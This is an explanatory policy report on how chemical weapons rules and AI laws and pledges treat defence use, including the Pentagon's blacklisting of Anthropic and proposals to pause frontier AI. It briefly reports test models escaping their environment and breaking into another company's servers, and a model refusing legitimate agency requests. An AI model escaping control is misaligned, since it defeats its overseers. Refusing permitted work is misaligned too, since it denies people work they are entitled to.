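Few governments accused Russia of breaking the treaty. The militants had explosives and had threatened to kill everyone, and most definitions of law enforcement include hostage rescue. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas but condemned the chaotic rescue that followed. The longer-term danger was that armies could develop, produce and practise with aerosols that knock people out, and describe all of this as law enforcement.

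In December 2021 the treaty's members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system does not count as law enforcement. Russia voted against the decision. It closes the most obvious gap on paper, but it came 19 years after the siege and interprets the treaty without amending it. It also does not cover other delivery methods, such as darts, or require anyone to declare stocks or research.

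Even the tear gas rule has proved hard to enforce. The treaty forbids riot control agents as a method of warfare, so the exemption is not meant to cover combat. In 2024 OPCW experts confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas, but did not say who had used it. Ukraine blames Russia, which denies it.

### A number, a declaration, an inspector and an end

The three exemptions differ in what an outsider can check:

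| | Submarine fuel | Protective work with Schedule 1 chemicals | Law enforcement chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on quantity | None | One tonne per country | None |
| What the country declares | Total quantity and composition | Chemicals, amounts and facilities, every year | Names of riot control agents |
| Inspection | Before and after use; terms during use still under negotiation | Regular visits | None |
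| When the exemption ends | When the material returns to peaceful use | No end date, but anything beyond the permitted purposes or the cap is banned | When the chemical becomes a method of warfare |

The protective exemption has the best record. Its numerical ceiling probably matters most, because without one a declaration of 400 kilograms means little, and an inspector has to guess at motives instead of weighing a drum. The ceiling would achieve little without inspection, though, since a country could declare 400 kilograms and keep ten tonnes. The tear gas case suggests that a rule on when an exemption ends is weak by itself. The rule was clear, but nobody knew how much gas was in store or where it went.

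A cap like the one-tonne rule would not work for submarines, because a bomb needs about 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium and a submarine of the Australian type probably carries hundreds. Any cap low enough to rule out a bomb would also rule out the submarine. Australia's reactors are welded shut, so inspectors could instead count the eight units, put seals on them and check the seals in port for three decades. Brazil will open its reactors to refuel them, so inspectors there will have to measure the fuel each time.

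## Which AI laws and safety agreements leave defence out?

Most of the main AI rules adopted since 2023 exclude military AI or never mention it. The one American rule written for defence agencies mainly directs them to adopt AI faster. None of these rules contains a limit like the one-tonne cap on nerve agents, or inspections like those used to check it.

| Rule or commitment | A model built only for defence | Form of the carve-out | Does it bind government use? |
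|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Excluded | Scope exclusion | Yes, except for defence and national security |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Excluded | Scope exclusion, plus an opt-out for national security | Yes, outside those areas |
| UN resolutions and scientific panel, 2024–2025 | Excluded | Scope exclusion | No |
| White House pledges, 2023, and Seoul commitments, 2024 | Unmentioned | Silence | No |
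| US Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Unmentioned | Silence | No |
| US security memorandum NSPM-11, 2026 | Covered | Waivers for some contractors | Yes |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Covered, with gaps | Definitions and redactions | No |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and requires testing and documentation for systems that could seriously harm people's safety or rights. Article 2(3), quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), exempts systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. An intelligence agency can therefore use even the banned kinds of system for these purposes without breaking the Act, though other laws may stop it.

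Because of the word "exclusively", a company can't escape the Act by finding one military customer for a product it also sells to hospitals. But the exclusion depends on how somebody uses a system as well as on how the company sells it. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory notes that guide courts in reading the law, covers the mixed cases:

| Situation | Civilian side | Military or security side |
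|---|---|---|
| A company sells a system for both defence and civilian purposes | The company must make it comply | Use is exempt |
| An army adopts a civilian system, with or without changes | Civilian sales must still comply | Use is exempt |
| Somebody uses a military system for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily | Whoever uses it this way must make it comply | Military use stays exempt |

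The Act does not apply if an intelligence service runs live face recognition at a railway station to look for foreign spies. But if the city police borrow the same system the next day to look for pickpockets, they break the Act, because it lets police use live face recognition in public only for a few serious purposes.

The EU AI Act's defence exclusion covers AI "systems", while its duties for the most powerful general-purpose AI apply to "models", the trained software that companies build systems on. The difference may matter, because a neighbouring paragraph on scientific research exempts both. A company that sells a frontier model in Europe still has to assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, even if armies also use it. A model trained only for a defence ministry would probably be exempt, because it would never go on the market and Article 2(3) also protects each country's authority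 over its national security.

### How national security got into the Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, exempted only systems for military purposes. National governments added defence and national security to the exemption in their 2022 version. The European Parliament kept the narrower wording in its June 2023 version, but the governments prevailed in the final talks. Investigate Europe, a group of journalists that obtained records of closed meetings, reported in January 2025 that France had led the campaign for a broad exemption. Governments had already tried to put almost the same words into a proposed law on electronic privacy.

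Some lawyers think Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act conflicts with earlier case law. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about telecoms companies keeping customers' data for security services, the EU's Court of Justice limited the national security exception, according to Verfassungsblog, to activities that governments carry out entirely by themselves. If a government imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers, that law still applies. Article 2(3) does not make this distinction, and Verfassungsblog argues that the case law should override it.

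That may go too far, because the court was deciding the reach of existing privacy law, and lawmakers are normally free to give a new law a narrower scope. The ruling still matters when an exempt AI system uses personal data from a private company. Data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights continue to apply in that case.

National security is also hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. EU law defines both as protection against serious threats to a society's fundamental interests. Under the court's test, a threat to national security is graver and is present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent. A software company can't apply that test when it sells a system, because it doesn't know what threats its customer will face.

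### The Council of Europe's opt-out

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence". For other work that protects national security, a country "shall not be required to apply" the convention, on the understanding that it respects international law, human rights and its democratic institutions.

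The second carve-out is less absolute than the EU's. Governments can choose to apply the convention to their intelligence services, and even those that decline accept some conditions, although these mostly repeat obligations they already had. A Verfassungsblog article argues that this exemption is particularly hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's best-known treaty, does not exclude national security.

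The defence exclusion has a simpler origin in the Council of Europe's 1949 founding statute, which keeps national defence out of the organisation's work, so the negotiators could hardly have included defence.

### Two tracks at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's first general resolution on AI, drafted by the United States and adopted without a vote in March 2024, applies only to AI systems "in the non-military domain". A Chinese-drafted resolution that July, on helping poorer countries develop AI, has the same limit. So do the 40-member scientific panel and the regular dialogue between governments that the Assembly created in August 2025. The panel can study the danger that a commercial chatbot will help someone make a biological weapon, but military AI is outside its remit.

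Governments discuss military AI separately from civilian AI. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 159 to 2 for a resolution on military AI proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. The resolution affirms that international law applies and requests a report. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Summits on military AI have produced only voluntary principles, and at the February 2026 summit in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed them, not including the United States or China.

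Separate tracks make sense because disarmament diplomats and development officials have different expertise. But the same general-purpose model can draft letters in one ministry and help plan air strikes in another, and no UN body is responsible for examining both uses.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary pledges at the White House. Eight more joined in September, among them Palantir and Scale AI, which do a lot of work for the Pentagon. The companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangers, to protect the models from theft, and to report publicly on what the models could do. The pledges include national security as a risk to test for, but nothing in them covers or excludes a model built for a defence customer.

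The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, also do not mention defence. Each company promised to publish a safety framework defining the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level.

Read literally, the promise not to develop a dangerous model has no exception for the Pentagon, because it applies to the model whoever the customer is. The reporting promise is weaker, because under the 2023 pledges companies agreed to report on significant public releases. A model that only an intelligence agency receives would not require a report.

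The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published also tie safeguards to what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and include no general exemption for armed forces. But Anthropic's October 2024 version let the company consider giving "trusted users", which could easily include a defence agency, a model with reduced safeguards if other controls offered equivalent assurance. Companies usually put their limits on military use in separate usage policies and contracts.

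### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding software weaknesses to release to the public. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, calls this a wake-up call for many in government. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary review in several steps:

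1. Officials develop a secret test of how well AI models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

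The order does not mention models built for defence. The review comes before a release to other partners, so a model built only for the Pentagon might never be reviewed. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models need review, and its own analysts want to use the best ones. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model during the 30 days, but those limits are not public.

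Officials finished the detailed framework by early August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either criterion. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them.

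Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit for access to the framework, quotes a White House official who admitted that the framework was not classified but said, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them." In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

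The review may be less voluntary for companies than it looks. The order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence, and Just Security pointed out that such a licence would need a basis in statute, which the order does not cite. But ten days after the signing, the administration used export controls against Anthropic. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and prepared a broad launch only after officials approved one in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. The think tank often criticises President Trump, but these events support its claim fairly well.

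The same pressure does not apply to the government's own use of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that federal policy has shifted from making models behave safely to protecting them and the country from attackers. A review designed around cyberattacks could miss other dangers in a military model, even if the model were submitted.

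### A memorandum for the security agencies

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which does bind government use. It requires the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role to adopt advanced models quickly and make sure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". They may not use it for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", though unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. The memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce these rules in court, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that it supports civil liberties in words only.

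The memorandum's firmest restraint bars any company from being able to switch off AI that American forces depend on. This rule came during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. If national security requires the relationship, an agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. This waiver lets an agency keep a contractor that may have been too restrictive, whereas the national security waiver in the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research could free government-funded scientists from a safety rule.

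The memorandum also cancelled its 2024 predecessor and the accompanying guidance, which included a public list of forbidden uses, such as removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The civilian rules for federal AI exclude national security systems, so the memorandum required a separate policy for those systems within 90 days, matching the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". A secret annex was due by the same date. Defence agencies therefore have their own rules, but the public can't see all of them, and the agencies do most of the enforcing themselves.

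### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident. They must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

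California's SB 53 has no general exemption for defence customers. Giving a model to any outside user counts as deploying it, so selling one to the Pentagon does too. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A company therefore need not assess the risk that the Air Force will lawfully kill people with its model, though it must still assess the risk that the model will escape the company's control.

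Companies may black out parts of their published documents to protect national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. This exemption is narrower than the EU's scope exclusion, because companies must still publish the documents and somebody may later be able to check how they used the exemption.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The governor and legislature agreed to make it similar to California's law, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Neither law binds the Pentagon itself, since American states cannot regulate federal agencies.

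### How good are the reasons for leaving defence out?

The lawmakers' main reason in Recital 24 is that the EU treaties leave national security to each member country. This adequately explains why the EU does not regulate a French intelligence service, but it is a weaker reason for exempting a private company that sells to one, especially after *La Quadrature du Net*.

Secrecy is a real concern for military AI, as it is for biodefence, but the need to keep records secret does not justify exempting defence systems from all testing requirements. The EU took a less drastic approach with the police, who register many of their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

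Defenders also argue that other law covers military AI. In Recital 24, lawmakers call public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force and other military AI. The laws of war govern an air strike that AI helped to plan, but they are much less useful when a model gets out of control during peacetime testing. According to Protect Democracy, models under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports within about six weeks. The public would be unlikely to see such reports if the same thing happened in a defence laboratory.

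Critics reply that the military and civilian models are often the same. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the national security enterprise "runs on AI infrastructure it does not own". Sharing models makes the exemptions less harmful in one way, because a developer that follows civilian safety rules will also supply the military with a safer model. According to Verfassungsblog, building a separate product just to escape the AI Act is unlikely to pay. However, agencies can customise a commercial model for far less than it costs to train a new one, and NSPM-11 encourages this when the standard version does not suit them. The customised version may lack the safeguards that made the original acceptable.

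Critics also complain that security agencies largely decide for themselves what counts as national security. Civil society groups fear that governments will stretch the term to cover border control, for example. The spyware Pegasus is a precedent. Its maker sold it to governments for fighting terrorism and serious crime. Several European governments used it, and its targets included journalists and opposition politicians. National authorities and the courts could reject a false claim of national security under the AI Act, but they would first have to learn about the system, and the exclusion makes that harder.

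### Were the exemptions the price of adoption?

The EU's AI Act provides the best evidence that defence exclusions were needed to win governments' agreement, though the evidence is incomplete. Governments asked for the national security exclusion, France pressed hard for it, and all 27 approved the compromise in February 2024. But France could not have blocked the Act alone. A blocking group would have needed at least four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population, and no such group is publicly known to have formed over this exclusion. In the last months, France objected mainly to the rules for general-purpose models. The Parliament had already offered to exempt military systems, so the governments' demand probably widened an exemption that the Act would have had anyway. Governments had first tried the wording in a proposed privacy law, which never passed and which the Commission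 announced in 2025 it would withdraw.

The 2023 and 2024 pledges provide no such evidence, because no company or government is known to have asked for defence to be left out. California passed a law that covers sales to the armed forces, but the Pentagon had no vote on it.

Limiting the American and Chinese UN resolutions of 2024 to non-military AI may have helped them pass without a vote. The scientific panel's remit also excluded military AI, but the United States still voted against the panel's appointment in February 2026, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2.

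## What happened when AI companies limited military use of their models?

At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Google all had published rules against some or all military uses of their AI. Within about thirteen months, all three had removed or loosened those rules. Anthropic kept two limits for its military customers, and in February 2026 the Trump administration blacklisted the company for refusing to drop them. American courts have since disagreed about whether the blacklisting was legal.

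### From bans to exceptions

| Company and date | Old rule | New rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No use of the service to harm people or to "develop or use weapons"; no separate ban on military work | Clearer rules, and room for national security work such as cyber defence |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use of its Llama models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Same wording, with an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors | American open models should stay ahead of Chinese ones |
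| Google, February 2025 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of forbidden uses; a promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights | Global competition, in which democracies should lead |

OpenAI's change let armed forces use its models for logistics, translation or planning, as long as they didn't use them to build weapons or hurt people. Meta's change was closer to a waiver, since the company chose which customers could ignore the rule. Google gave up the most specific promise. It had adopted its list in 2018 after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google said at the time that it would keep working with the military in other areas.

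Meta's ban on military use of its Llama models was already weak when the company announced an exception to it. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military use. Anyone can download these models, so the ban mainly restrained American contractors, who had reason to respect the licence.

No government is publicly known to have demanded these three changes. The companies had commercial reasons to make them, and military work followed. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work on drone defence with Anduril, an American weapons company. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the military's relationship with these four companies as intimate,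 based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

### Anthropic's two remaining limits

Anthropic had been loosening its rules too. In June 2024 it announced contractual exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

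Throughout this period, Anthropic prohibited the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human. For two years the Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review, and in March 2025 it began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude built for national security customers.

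### The February ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

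Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated its product as essential to it.

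Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The formal papers, dated 3 March, relied on two laws. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

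### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

The Pentagon mainly argues that authority over military operations belongs to the elected president and the Senate-confirmed defence secretary, not to a software supplier. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, the objection is strong, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's approval.

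Officials also argued that the two limits were unnecessary. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Military directive 3000.09 already requires autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

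In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He opposed autonomous weapons because today's models made too many mistakes to choose targets unsupervised, though he thought such weapons might eventually prove vital. Anthropic had offered to do joint research with the Pentagon to make these weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

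He objected to surveillance partly because of a gap in the law, and a promise to act lawfully would not close it. Officials can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. These records are scattered and mostly harmless individually, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, at a scale no team of analysts could manage.

The reliability argument is easier for a supplier to make, because manufacturers routinely say what their equipment cannot safely do, and Anthropic knows its models' failures better than most customers do. The surveillance argument is more political, since Amodei objected to some uses even if they were legal and the models worked perfectly. A company may still decline to sell for such uses. The Pentagon may also buy from another supplier, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch.

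Directive 3000.09 is also weaker than it sounds. It does not require a human to approve each attack, it lets a senior official waive its review process in cases of urgent military need, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. If officials really had no interest in the two forbidden uses, Anthropic's clauses would have blocked little of what they planned. The dispute was probably more about who could decide on those uses later, when the models had improved or the policy had changed.

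### The terms other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the action against Anthropic and said it had secured limits on the same two uses. It published parts of the contract, then amended them within days after heavy criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms, as amended |
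|---|---|---|
| General rule | Broad military use, apart from two prohibitions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | The model will not independently direct them "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where the law permits it | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws"; covers personal data bought from companies |
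| Company's means of checking | None once the model is on military systems | Runs the model in the cloud with its own safety filters and cleared staff |

The two companies' limits on weapons differ in substance. OpenAI's promise applies only where another rule already requires human control, and directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" judgment without specifying how much. OpenAI says the rules in force when it signed will continue to apply under its contract. The published text cites the directive by date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence on human control refers only to law, regulation or Department policy, without a date.

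The amended surveillance term is much closer to what Anthropic wanted because it specifically covers bought data, the gap Amodei had described. But an agency that collects Americans' data while looking for foreigners could still say it did not do so intentionally. An agency could also cite the phrase about applicable laws to argue that a lawful programme cannot break the contract.

One practical advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that its staff may be able to notice misuse. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater", though he was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer. Whether the filters work depends on details that neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published.

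Other companies accepted looser terms. xAI agreed in February to all lawful uses on classified systems. The Information reported in April that Google had signed a classified agreement covering "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported terms, the system was "not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and Google had no right to veto lawful government decisions. The wording on surveillance and weapons is more a statement of expectations than a prohibition, and it gives Google little to enforce.

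### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two designations rested on different statutes. In San Francisco it challenged the designation under section 3252, a procurement law for national security systems, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. In Washington it challenged the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

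Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures on 26 March with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a law meant to guard against sabotage.

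The government's security case had changed during the lawsuit. In March Michael swore that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. But Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it could not reach a model once it was running on military systems. Government lawyers then argued that the company might hide something harmful in a later version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only difference was their distrust of Anthropic. In June, some National Security Agency analysts suddenly lost access to a Claude model because of the government's own export order.

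The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. It refused to suspend the parallel designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

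This worry has some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because its safeguards did not suit the agency's work. But Anthropic fixed the problem, and Claude Gov's monitoring system cannot interrupt the model. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it.

Its lawyers replied that testing could not settle the matter. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* quotes them as calling AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that officials cannot evaluate them like hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas had made a similar point at the May hearing, saying that "the model is still unpredictable". But unpredictability also makes a model a poor choice for an autonomous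 weapon, which was Amodei's reason for refusing that use.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the sort of danger the law was written for (quoted by ABC News). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own record described different threats. Their reading seems better, because a saboteur hides what a product will do, whereas Anthropic had put its limits in the contract.

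The ruling could affect many other suppliers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns of more uncertainty for government contractors. CCIA, a technology industry association, had supported Anthropic in court, so it was not neutral. But if openly refusing a use can count as a supply-chain risk, any company that negotiates limits with the Pentagon has to consider that it might be excluded.

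Both rulings stood when last reported. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies, and with military contractors on unrelated work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own purchases. The two courts disagree on whether the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Axios reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. Its earlier appeal of her injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

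On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably grant the request. Morse noted that the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Limits in law

Some members of Congress have tried to limit military AI by law rather than leave the limits to contracts. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who once worked at the CIA and the Pentagon, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. The HALO Act and the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would also set limits on military AI.

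A statute would answer the Pentagon's best objection, since elected legislators would set the limits. It would also bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. The defence authorisation bill is a more promising route than a separate bill, because Congress has passed the annual bill every year for more than six decades. That made the 2027 bill an obvious choice for supporters of limits. Congress had used the 2025 bill to state that AI should not weaken human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

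Legislators could still add their own exemptions, as they did in 1998 when they let the president refuse chemical weapons inspections. If a limit on autonomous weapons included a similar waiver, it might not restrain the Pentagon much more than directive 3000.09 does.

### What one company's refusal achieved

Anthropic's refusal applied only to its own models, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon had fast-tracked the move and was already deploying frontier models tuned for military use. The Pentagon can take the uses Anthropic forbids to a company with weaker terms. This is a kind of displacement, although the work was already military and only changed suppliers.

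Anthropic's refusal had some effect on what others promised. OpenAI added its term on bought data only after the dispute had made surveillance a public issue, and Slotkin's bill covers both uses that Anthropic had refused. Google, Meta and OpenAI had loosened their general bans in 2024 and 2025 without a comparable public dispute, and got no new legal limits on the Pentagon in return.

Anthropic had some bargaining power because its models were good. In April, while the government was defending the blacklisting in court, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model for finding software weaknesses, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Officials evidently did not consider Anthropic too dangerous to deal with. But that bargaining power lasts only while rivals lack equally good models, and it did not save the company's classified work at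 the Pentagon.

Unlike an ordinary customer, the state could threaten to compel supply, cut the company off from other agencies and scare away its commercial partners. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic was penalised for refusing to provide an escape clause, whereas in Rosendorff and Milner's model the penalty falls on the government that uses one. The security memorandum that Trump signed in June makes part of this pressure permanent by directing agencies to drop contractors that repeatedly act against its policies.

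Lin's ruling restricts how far the government can go in punishing a company that refuses, but the Pentagon can still choose a more accommodating supplier. Even if Anthropic's two limits had stayed in the contract, the company would have had little control, because it could not see the military's prompts or enforce the limits technically. It would have had to trust the Pentagon to obey them.

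## What would a defence exemption do to an AI pause or slowdown?

In the second half of 2026, AI company employees, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and two members of Congress proposed ways to slow or stop development of the most powerful AI models. Their proposals mainly concern companies. If one became law, someone would have to decide whether the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could keep training models that everyone else had to stop training.

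### Whom the proposals would bind

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to IFP, an American think tank, they wanted the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI does the work of building better AI, through international coordination. They left it to others to decide when to use that capacity and on whom.

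*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), calls for legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan, that an agency could also block a training run.

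The plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, but it would still affect a lot of military work because companies train most of the models that armed forces use. Companies would have to assess a frontier model as soon as they started training it or using it internally, so a model built only for the Pentagon would not be exempt just because it was never released, as it probably would be under the EU's AI Act. The plan would not cover a government laboratory that trained its own model. It is also unclear what would happen if one agency blocked a training run that another had ordered.

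Anthropic's own slowdown has a small exemption for safety and security work. According to Parekh, the company waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, but safety and security staff can use it immediately. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A company could pause general release and still supply selected government customers.

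OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only as safeguards prove adequate. As Parekh points out, they named no role for government and no means of enforcement. The agreement would therefore not have bound a defence ministry with its own model. OpenAI had argued in an earlier paper, *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI. An elected government could use those processes to exempt its own armed forces.

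The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, states that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, and does not mention the armed forces or other federal agencies.

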